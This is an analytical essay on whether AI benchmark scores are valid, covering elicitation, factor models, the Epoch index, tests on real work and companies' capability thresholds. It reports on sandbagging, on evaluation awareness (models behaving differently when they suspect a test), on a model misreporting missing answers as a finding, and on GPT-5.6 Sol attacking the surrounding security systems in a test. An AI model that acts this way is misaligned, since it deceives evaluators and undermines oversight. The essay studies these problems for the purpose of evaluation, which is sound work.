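METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the long-term trend, a small amount of information from Anthropic and what it saw in the tests. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below the level of its human engineers and called METR's testing consistent with that. The testing is consistent with that judgment, but the results on the 38 software tasks would also have been consistent with a considerably stronger model, so the model's poor choices on the open-ended task are better evidence for it.

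By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on the company's scores for 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, along with a few of METR's own tests. If nearly all of the benchmarks have automatic graders, they probably share the same gaps, so the number of them is less reassuring than it looks. METR (2026) worded its later conclusion about Mythos 5.2 more carefully, calling the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

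### Getting the model's best performance

Harder tasks help find the upper limit of a model's ability only if elicitation is good enough to bring out its best performance. Poor scaffolds, small budgets and refusals can each lower performance, and each has its own check.

An evaluator can check for a poor scaffold by trying several and seeing whether the failures persist. Taking the best result biases the score slightly upward. If five scaffolds each have a true pass rate of 50%, and the evaluator runs each on 40 tasks, the best of the five will score about 59% on average through luck alone, assuming their results vary independently. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. The bias matters less for a claim that the model can't do something, because it makes the model look more capable and the evaluator more cautious.

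The evaluator can check whether the budget is large enough by raising it until the score stops rising. If a system passes 30% of tasks on $10 each, 38% on $20 and 46% on $40, then 46% is not its maximum score. Tests can easily allow less than real users spend. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use in November at $23,000 a day. These sums cover many tasks, but a test that allows a few dollars per task is still poor evidence of what such a user could achieve.

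Refusals can make a score meaningless as a measure of the underlying model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to everyone, and both have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and in Anthropic's apps a request that looks like hacking goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. As a result, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tasks such as writing exploits.

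Which form to test depends on the claim. Fable 5's score shows what an ordinary customer gets while the safeguards hold. To measure what an attacker gets by defeating them, an evaluator needs Mythos 5's score. Fable 5 also has safeguards against frontier AI development, including building the software that trains very large models, so an evaluator who used it to test AI research skills could unintentionally measure an Opus model on some tasks.

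Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, is a stronger check. The evaluator trains the model on correct solutions to some of the tasks and tests it on others. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already and the original test failed to draw it out. If the score barely moves, that supports the claim that the model lacks the ability. The result is harder to interpret after long training, which may have taught the model something new. The method also requires correct solutions to train on, which nobody has for the hardest research problems, and a level of access to the model that companies rarely give outsiders.

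Evaluators can also compare the score with what skilled people get out of the model. A person can notice when the model is stuck and redirect it, which most scaffolds do badly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot's only task was an optimisation task with quick feedback, so it provides little evidence about the untested parts of research.

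At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A test that allowed no human help might have recorded many of those tasks as failures. The resulting score would be accurate for unaided work but would understate what a competent person could accomplish with the system.

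### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have a reason to fail a hacking test, for example, if it could predict that its developer would restrict it for scoring high. Better scaffolds and bigger budgets won't fix this, because the model can fail on purpose with those too.

METR looked for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that sandbagging was unlikely. The same review caught many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some kinds of misconduct. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

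Both forms of evidence have weaknesses. The checklist depends on the developer's knowledge and candour. Reading a model's reasoning reveals underperformance only if the model writes about it, and AISI has found that models often cheat without mentioning it. The reasoning may also be getting harder to follow. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and heavier in jargon than that of earlier models.

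Fine-tuning is a useful check for sandbagging because it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. Training on correct solutions rewards the model for succeeding, so a model that had been holding back should improve quickly. If a model fails simple hacking tasks but passes harder programming tasks that need the same skills, something other than ability is probably lowering its score. Refusals and gaps in training could also cause this pattern, so the evaluator should test a version of the model without refusals before suspecting sandbagging. Anthropic used such a "helpful-only" version in part of its investigation of Mythos 5.

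### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging requires a model to infer that it may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This awareness is a problem for validity even without sandbagging. A score is useful because the evaluator expects the system to behave in use as it did in the test. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test measures its behaviour under conditions that don't match those in use.

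A model that recognises a benchmark may raise its capability score by looking up the published answers, or lower it by holding back. Claims about conduct are more vulnerable to this effect than claims about skill, because a model can behave well just because it suspects it is being watched, but knowing it is in a test doesn't enable it to write a working program.

Recent models often show signs of awareness that they are being evaluated. On Senior SWE-Bench, Fable 5 did so about three times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. The lower awareness in deployment is direct evidence that the model's state in a test can differ from its state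 in use, but it doesn't show how much that difference affects the model's behavior.

Counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested gives a lower bound on how often it recognises the test, provided that the reviewer raises no false alarms. If a model mentions the test in 49% of runs, the true rate could be anything from 49% to 100%. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because models may differ in how often they mention a test they recognise. If two models each recognise the test in 60% of runs, but one mentions it in 80% of those runs and the other in 25%, the counts would be 48% and 15%. A gap like the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 could therefore come partly from a difference in what the models write down. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would also lower the count without making the tests more realistic.

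Anthropic therefore also examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was aware of being tested but didn't say so in its text. This works only if researchers have identified the right pattern of activity, since a detector may respond to text that merely resembles a test. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack.

Anthropic also tried a more informative experiment, suppressing the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changed. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour in the test probably depended on recognising the test. If nothing changes, either the awareness made no difference or the suppression missed it. A change isn't conclusive either, because suppression can have side effects. When Anthropic suppressed awareness of the grader in coding tasks, Mythos 5 communicated differently. Comparing the altered model with records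 of ordinary use would help show whether suppression had brought its behaviour closer to what users see.

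## Comparing the score with other tests and with real work

Evaluators can also check a score against evidence from outside the test, such as the system's results on other tests and the work it does for the people who use it. This evidence comes in three kinds:

- Convergent evidence: the scores agree with other measures of the same ability. Models that do well on MATH, a set of competition problems, should also do well on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.
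- Discriminant evidence: the scores agree less with measures of other abilities. MATH scores should predict FrontierMath scores better than they predict scores on a geography quiz.
- Predictive evidence: the scores forecast a result that matters outside testing. If a firm tries several coding systems, its engineers should later accept more changes from the systems with higher scores.

Convergent evidence (a score correlates with other tests of the same ability) is weak without discriminant evidence (it correlates less with tests of different abilities). If MATH scores predicted geography scores as well as they predicted scores on other math tests, we would have evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, but no reason to call that ability mathematical reasoning.

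### Explaining many scores by a few abilities

Nineteen tests have 171 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one at a time. A latent factor model summarises them by assuming that a few hidden abilities, plus error, produce all the scores. With two abilities, the equation for one benchmark is:

- Score = *L*₁*f*₁ + *L*₂*f*₂ + *e*

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the AI model's abilities, and the loadings *L*₁ and *L*₂ show how strongly the benchmark depends on each. The term *e* is error specific to that benchmark, such as points lost to an unusual answer format.

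For example, an algebra test might load 0.8 on mathematics and 0.1 on general knowledge, and a trivia quiz might load 0.1 on mathematics and 0.9 on general knowledge. An AI model that is two units above average in mathematics and one unit below in general knowledge should score 1.5 units above average on the algebra test and 0.7 below on the quiz. In practice, researchers see only the scores, so they estimate the abilities and loadings jointly from which scores rise and fall together across many AI models. Two mathematics tests that load heavily on the same factor provide convergent evidence, and a trivia quiz that barely loads on that factor provides discriminant evidence.

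Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), reviews two attempts to apply this method to language models. In a study of 29 models, the factor that explained the most variation in scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size (the number of learned weights). In a study of 591 models, one factor, which the researchers called "Artificial General Ability", explained 65.6% of the variation. Kearns suspects that both factors are largely stand-ins for model size.

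The same problem would arise in a school that gave the same tests to pupils aged 5 to 15. Reading and arithmetic scores would rise together because both improve with age, and a factor model that left out age might attribute most of the differences to one general ability. That wouldn't show that reading and arithmetic are the same skill. The school would have to compare pupils of the same age to find out whether they are.

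### Accounting for size and error together

Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict a model's score from its size or the computation used to train it, usually with an S-shaped curve. A later version uses principal component analysis to summarize a model's scores on existing benchmarks, then predicts its score on a new benchmark from that summary. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. It has no error term, so if a model loses points on one benchmark because it misreads the answer format, the summary treats the loss as a difference in ability.

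Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

- Ability = *w* × log(size) + the part that size doesn't explain
- Transformed score = loadings × abilities + error

The transformation makes the relation between ability and the original score S-shaped. It also accounts for guessing, since a model that picks answers at random will still get about half of them right on a test with two options per question.

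Kearns fitted the model to 4,395 openly available language models and 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between sets was 0.64. It was 0.93 for two sets that both involve recalling details from a list, but only 0.11 for a sports set and a logic set, which is some convergent and discriminant evidence. After Kearns removed the effect of the number of weights, the average fell to 0.48. The remaining correlation may reflect general ability, but it may also reflect better training data or longer training, which the number of weights doesn't capture.

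An ordinary factor model attributed 72% of the variation it explained to a single factor. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns presents the lack of a dominant factor as an advantage of the structured model, but it seems to come from the S-shaped curve rather than from including size. A version with the curve and no information about size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity but slightly worsened the plain measures of fit.

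To test prediction, Kearns left out each set of puzzles in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of the results on the missing set to predict the strongest 20%. This resembles forecasting how better models will perform from the results of existing ones.

| Method | Average squared error on the strongest 20% |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
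| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 sets. If the methods were equally good, it would win at least that many about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference comes from one set, which tests reasoning about sequences of events. The thesis therefore makes a good case for using several scores rather than size alone, but a much weaker case for preferring its method to principal components.

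The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. Researchers who used an earlier version of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly because many were redundant. Kearns adds that language models may not form a population in the usual statistical sense, because companies tend to release only the ones that do well in internal tests.

### When tests agree for the wrong reason

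Kearns hopes that combining many benchmarks will average out the faults of each one, including contamination. This works for independent faults, but it won't remove the effect of a shortcut that works on every test, because that shortcut raises all the scores.

In an invented example, differences in ability contribute one unit of variance to each test score and independent error contributes another, so any two tests have a correlation of 1/2 = 0.5. Some models then start looking up answers on all the tests, which adds three units of variance unrelated to ability. The correlation rises to 4/5 = 0.8, although ability now accounts for only a fifth of the variance in each score. Averaging 100 such tests would remove nearly all the independent error, but about three-quarters of the variance in the average would still come from looking up answers.

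A factor model fitted to these scores would find one strong factor, but the correlations would not show that this factor mostly reflected a shortcut. To find that out, the evaluator has to add a test on which the shortcut cannot work, such as unpublished tasks without network access. If the models rank very differently on that test, the agreement among the earlier scores was probably misleading.

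The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Merging reduces the effect of a fault in any one benchmark, and the index can continue after individual benchmarks saturate. But benchmarks will tend to rank models from different years similarly because newer models are better at nearly everything, so a good fit to one scale is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure one ability.

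Comparing models of the same generation removes much of that effect, and differences then appear. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports separate scores for parts of the index:

| Model | Whole index | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part, a record at the time. A firm that wants help with software but chooses by the overall index score would pick the model with the lower software score. However, the difference between the models is small, and the scores vary slightly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164, presumably because Epoch re-estimates the index as new results come in.

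The index also inherits any gaps and shortcuts that its benchmarks share, however many of them Epoch adds.

### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

Epoch has also tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its regular work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results against the standards it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

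The failures included errors of judgement that an automatic grader might miss. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. The models generally did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, which agrees with METR's results on judgement tasks.

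Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is good evidence that a record index score does not mean a model can replace an Epoch researcher. It is less informative about whether the index predicts performance at work, because a pass-or-fail test that every model fails cannot show whether models with higher index scores do better. The rubric scores are more useful for that, and in October the two models with the best rubric scores were also at or near the top of the index.

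An all-or-nothing standard can also hide progress. If each task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will complete about 1% of tasks. At 95%, it will complete about 60%. Real requirements differ in difficulty and are not independent, but a model's score could still stay near zero for some time and then rise quickly.

The choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So the remaining tasks are ones that models have not yet mastered. To measure how much of the job AI can do, Epoch would have to keep the mastered tasks and weight each task by the time its staff spend on it. Grading some employees' work blind against the same rubric would also help, because human work often falls short too,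 as METR found when maintainers reviewed code changes.

A test based on real work can still have shortcuts. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares AI and human work on design and other projects. In a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge who looked only at the picture would have overrated the work. The Center has built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but it still considers human judges necessary.

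### The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete

A company's records of its own AI use offer predictive evidence on a much larger scale. OpenAI published such data on 18 November 2026, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated success rates for research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's type of curve to the two success rates, assuming that tasks in each band cluster around its geometric middle, and are not OpenAI's own figures.

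| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are rough because they extend the curve far below the shortest band. Still, the October figure is close to the one Naam uses to argue that benchmark extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam uses benchmarks to estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. However, OpenAI's staff may not have been using the best models on that date. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

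The two sides of that ratio measure different things. The benchmark side converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons instead of using direct measurements by METR, so it depends on the conversion as well as on the benchmarks. The 26.7-hour estimate is also above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR considered results from its older suite unreliable.

For internal work, the method in OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to judge success, estimated how long a human would take and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If the November figures use the same method, errors in the classifier or the time estimates would shift the horizon. People may also have different knowledge in the two settings. METR's human testers generally start with the same instructions as the AI system. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project,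 the same work would count as a shorter task at OpenAI than at METR.

OpenAI and METR also define success differently. OpenAI counts a task as a success only if nobody steps in, but a researcher may interrupt an agent that would eventually have succeeded. In METR's tests, the agent can continue until it finishes or runs out of budget. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices of task could explain some of the improvement.

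Some requests at work may also be impossible, such as when a researcher asks an agent to get an unworkable idea to work. Naam takes up this objection in an addendum, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of how much it matters. If 30% of requests in both bands were impossible, the agents would have completed 66% of the possible tasks in the shorter band and 50% in the longer one. The implied 80% horizon for possible tasks would be about 1.3 hours instead of 16 minutes. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to about sevenfold, so even a large share of impossible requests would not remove it.

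The gap doesn't depend entirely on Naam's conversion either. METR put the best recent models at about a working week on its harder November suite. That is 40 hours, about 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October figures imply at 50% success. This comparison has most of the same problems, but both figures come from observed attempts.

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon poorly predicts which requests an agent will complete unaided inside a company. But the 33-fold figure combines real weaknesses of the models with differences in tasks, timing and scoring, so it can't be used as a correction factor. To separate these effects, OpenAI could give METR's tasks to its internal agents under OpenAI's rules, or METR could score a sample of OpenAI's requests under METR's rules.

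Naam's other claim, that real capability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict, depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly changes, but the 50% horizon grows about 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's recent estimates of 3.6 to 4 months. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones. Those failures matter a great deal to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and less to a researcher who can check the result and try again.

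### A randomised comparison of researchers

OpenAI's data cannot show how much a better model speeds up research, because researchers choose both the tasks and how to use the agents. METR's pilot avoided this problem by setting the task and assigning the models at random. Better researchers could not choose the newer model, so the groups could differ in skill only by chance. People with Fable 5 progressed 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6.

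The speed-up of 1.8 compares two AI models, so it does not show how much either helps over having no AI. It also counts only active human time. A model that worked for hours while the participant did something else could save a lot of human effort without finishing the project much sooner.

The ratio also depends on when the comparison stops. If the Opus 4.6 group had nearly stopped improving after five of its eight hours, a small advantage in the final result would look like a large time saving. Comparing the groups' whole progress curves would show whether this happened. METR published the pilot as a research note, which receives less review than its main research.

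Another METR study produced a number close to 1.8, but the two numbers don't confirm each other because they measure different things. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That number describes how fast a company's models improved, while 1.8 describes how fast people completed one task with a particular model. Either could change without the other.

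### Whether the ranking can still be right

Many people use benchmarks only to choose between models, which doesn't require an accurate score. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks can rank models reliably even when their absolute scores mislead. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Reliable rankings would help explain how flawed tests could still drive progress, since researchers could choose the better method without knowing exactly how good it was.

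Recent results give this view some support. Models score very low on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. These two models also lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, although the two measures give very different impressions of how capable they are. The order of the two models is less certain, because the gap of 2.9 percentage points is only about six tasks.

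A ranking also depends on what the test counts. Safety filters sometimes block GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues published a second leaderboard that leaves out those fields and gives partial credit. They consider both leaderboards defensible. A laboratory that needs help with biology should count a refusal as a failure, but someone comparing the underlying models should not.

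Shortcuts preserve a ranking only if models use them to a similar extent. In an invented example, two models pass some tasks honestly and use shortcuts to pass a share of the rest:

| | Honest pass rate | Both use shortcuts on 40% of the rest | A uses them on 10%, B on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 76% | 64% |
| Model B | 55% | 73% | 73% |

When both models use shortcuts equally often, both scores are too high and A's lead shrinks from five points to three. When B uses shortcuts more often, it scores nine points higher than A, even though A is the better model. B would match A's score by using shortcuts on only 20% of the tasks it could not pass honestly.

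Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also swapped ranks on SWE-bench Multilingual when Cursor restricted access to the web and the project history, though the gaps were small enough that chance could partly explain them. Hardt's argument is therefore safest when the evaluator has measured how often each model takes shortcuts, or has tested all the models with the shortcuts blocked.

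## Weighing the consequences of using the score

A score that ranks two models in the wrong order causes harm only if someone acts on it. Buyers use scores to choose a model, developers to decide what to train next, and companies and regulators to decide which safeguards a model needs. Messick counted the effects of such decisions as part of validity, an idea known as consequential validity. Other theorists agree that the effects matter but consider them separate from validity.

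### Whether consequences are part of validity

Messick wanted evidence for the decisions people base on a test score, as well as for the score itself. Shepard illustrates this with school readiness tests, which claim to identify children who should wait a year before starting regular kindergarten. Such a test may predict school performance well, but the school also assumes that low-scoring children do better after the extra year than they would have without it. Comparative studies found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm. A publisher who reports only the correlation between scores and performance therefore hasn't justified the delay.

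Messick was mainly concerned with harm that comes from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance, as when a good mechanic loses a job because the written test was hard to read. Such harm can alert the tester to a fault in the test. He did not think that every bad effect makes a test invalid. People who fail a sound driving test lose something, but the test has worked as intended.

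W. James Popham, an American testing specialist, replied in 1997 that testers should study consequences but that including them in validity would muddle the concept. An accurate inference from a score remains accurate even if someone misuses the score. The causal account of Borsboom and his colleagues has the same implication, because later uses of a score cannot change whether the ability caused it. Suppose a hacking benchmark ranks models perfectly, and criminals use it to choose a model. It would be odd to call the benchmark invalid for that reason, since the danger comes from its accuracy.

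Messick and his critics would agree about most of the failures in AI testing. If leaked answers inflate a score and a hospital buys the wrong system, both would fault the measurement. They disagree about accurate scores that have bad effects. Messick would require an evaluator who recommends a use to have evidence about its effects before calling that use valid, while his critics would let the evaluator stop at the measurement and leave investigating the effects to whoever sets the policy.

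If judging consequences is a separate job, as the critics propose, it may never get done. Shepard observed that validity studies that begin with the meaning of scores typically never get to consequences. Under Messick's approach, however, people who dislike a policy may start to doubt the test behind it. A sensible compromise is to write separate judgements of the measurement and its use, and to require both before anyone acts.

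### How a published score changes later models

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks. One of its themes is that benchmarks help shape AI as well as measure it, because they influence how developers train and adjust their models. The review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

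Suppose each million dollars of general training raises a model's ability and its benchmark score by one point, while each million spent on practice with test-like problems raises the score by three points and does nothing for ability. One company spends $10 million on general training, and its model gains 10 points on both. A rival spends $5 million on each, and its model gains five points of ability and 20 points of score. If the two models started level, the rival's is now 10 points ahead on the benchmark and five points behind in ability.

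Evidence of validity can go out of date. A benchmark that accurately predicted performance on real work before anyone trained for it may predict it poorly a year after companies began advertising their scores. Even critics of consequential validity would call this a validity problem, because differences in the score now have a different cause. The evaluator has to compare scores with real work again for newer models.

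Safety scores can become targets too. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice critics call safetywashing.

Using a score as a target also rewards the wrong conduct. NIST sees a penalty for models that keep to the intent of the instructions. If buyers choose by rank, or a developer keeps whichever version of a model scores highest, that penalty influences which models people build and use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test the company designed after the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task in 56% of runs. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did. On a benchmark that can be exploited in a similar way, Astra's better conduct could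 lower its score.

### How evidence of capability becomes a duty

Companies also use test results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for new safeguards. The two best-known policies of this kind are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
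|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
| Evidence | Automated tests with preset warning levels, expert studies where needed, and overall judgement | Tests of capability and conduct, set out with the company's reasoning in regular Risk Reports |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
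| What follows | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Company safeguards for each threshold, and recommendations for the whole industry |

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. If the results stay below the warning levels, the safety group may conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or testing by outside experts. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. This guards against underestimating the model, provided that the safety group allows for a large enough gap between the test results and what users may later achieve.

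On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company acted before it had proof. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it tightened security, paused work on Astra that did not meet the new rules and began monitoring the model's use as an agent. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it released the model with added safeguards.

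Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The answers might have leaked, which could have made the score a false alarm, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered and used two flaws that it could not have memorised, because nobody had reported them.

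OpenAI's framework does not specify the probability at which a threshold counts as reached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that without a stated level of assurance, the framework commits the company to little. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of Critical models until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI decides both whether the rule applies and what satisfies it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

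GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development, so it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

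Under those recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause catastrophe. The recommendations do not specify which tests would settle the matter, and Anthropic admits that it cannot yet do so in detail. This flexibility is useful because a fixed pass mark on a contaminated test would trigger the wrong duties. But a company under commercial pressure can more easily persuade itself of an argument than change a number it has already published. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in certain cases, mainly when a model crosses the research-automation threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information.

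The thresholds can change. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. The revision may well be an improvement, but the same test results can lead to different duties before and after such a change. To understand what a decision implies about a model, a reader therefore needs to know which version of the policy applied. Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

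OpenAI puts its findings about a model's abilities in a Capabilities Report and those about protections in a Safeguards Report, much as Popham would separate measurement from use. Anthropic's Risk Reports combine both and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which is closer to Messick's single judgement.

### Benchmarks in regulation

Governments have begun to base legal duties on similar evidence. According to Eriksson and colleagues, benchmarks help show whether high-risk systems meet the European Union AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also help regulators decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a classification that brings extra obligations. The companies' own policies now overlap with the law, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the European rules and a Californian law.

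The review warns against trusting benchmarks too much and argues that they should face the same demands for transparency, fairness and explainability as the models they test. The researchers started from well-known critiques, followed the citations, and kept publications that were mainly about the limitations of benchmarks. Such a search would find few benchmarks that worked well, so the review is better for identifying possible faults than for estimating how common they are.

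Regulation also gives companies a reason to want low scores. A developer benefits from a high score on a coding benchmark that customers read, but may benefit from a low score on a weapons test if a high one would bring new duties. According to the review, developers can train models to underperform. They can also lower the score without cheating, by using a small budget or a poor scaffold. Regulators should therefore look for shortcuts when a company advertises an ability, and for weak elicitation when it says its model lacks one.

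### Two errors with opposite costs

Which error is worse depends on the decision.

| Decision | If the test overstates ability | If the test understates ability |
|---|---|---|
| A firm chooses a system for its work | It relies on the system for work it cannot do | It passes over a useful system |
| A developer decides on safeguards | It restricts a model that was not dangerous | It releases a dangerous model without protection |

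Needless restrictions obstruct legitimate work and use up computation and time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Sol's hacking safeguards, which block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, can get in the way of harmless users. Astra's safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computation equal to roughly 20% of the computation it monitors. The company also paused some training for two weeks, partly in response to Astra and partly in response to the July break-in.

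Failing to detect a dangerous ability could do far more harm. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

These costs determine how sure a developer should be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, and suppose that missing it costs *R* times as much as a needless safeguard. If a needless safeguard costs one unit, then:

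- Expected cost of acting = 1 − *p*
- Expected cost of not acting = *pR*
- Act if *p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

If *R* is 20, the developer should add safeguards once *p* passes 1/21, or about 4.8%. With 100 models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, safeguarding all of them wastes about 90 units on harmless models, while safeguarding none loses about 200 units (10 dangerous models at 20 units each). If the chance is only 3%, safeguarding all of them wastes about 97 units and safeguarding none loses about 60, so the safeguards aren't worthwhile.

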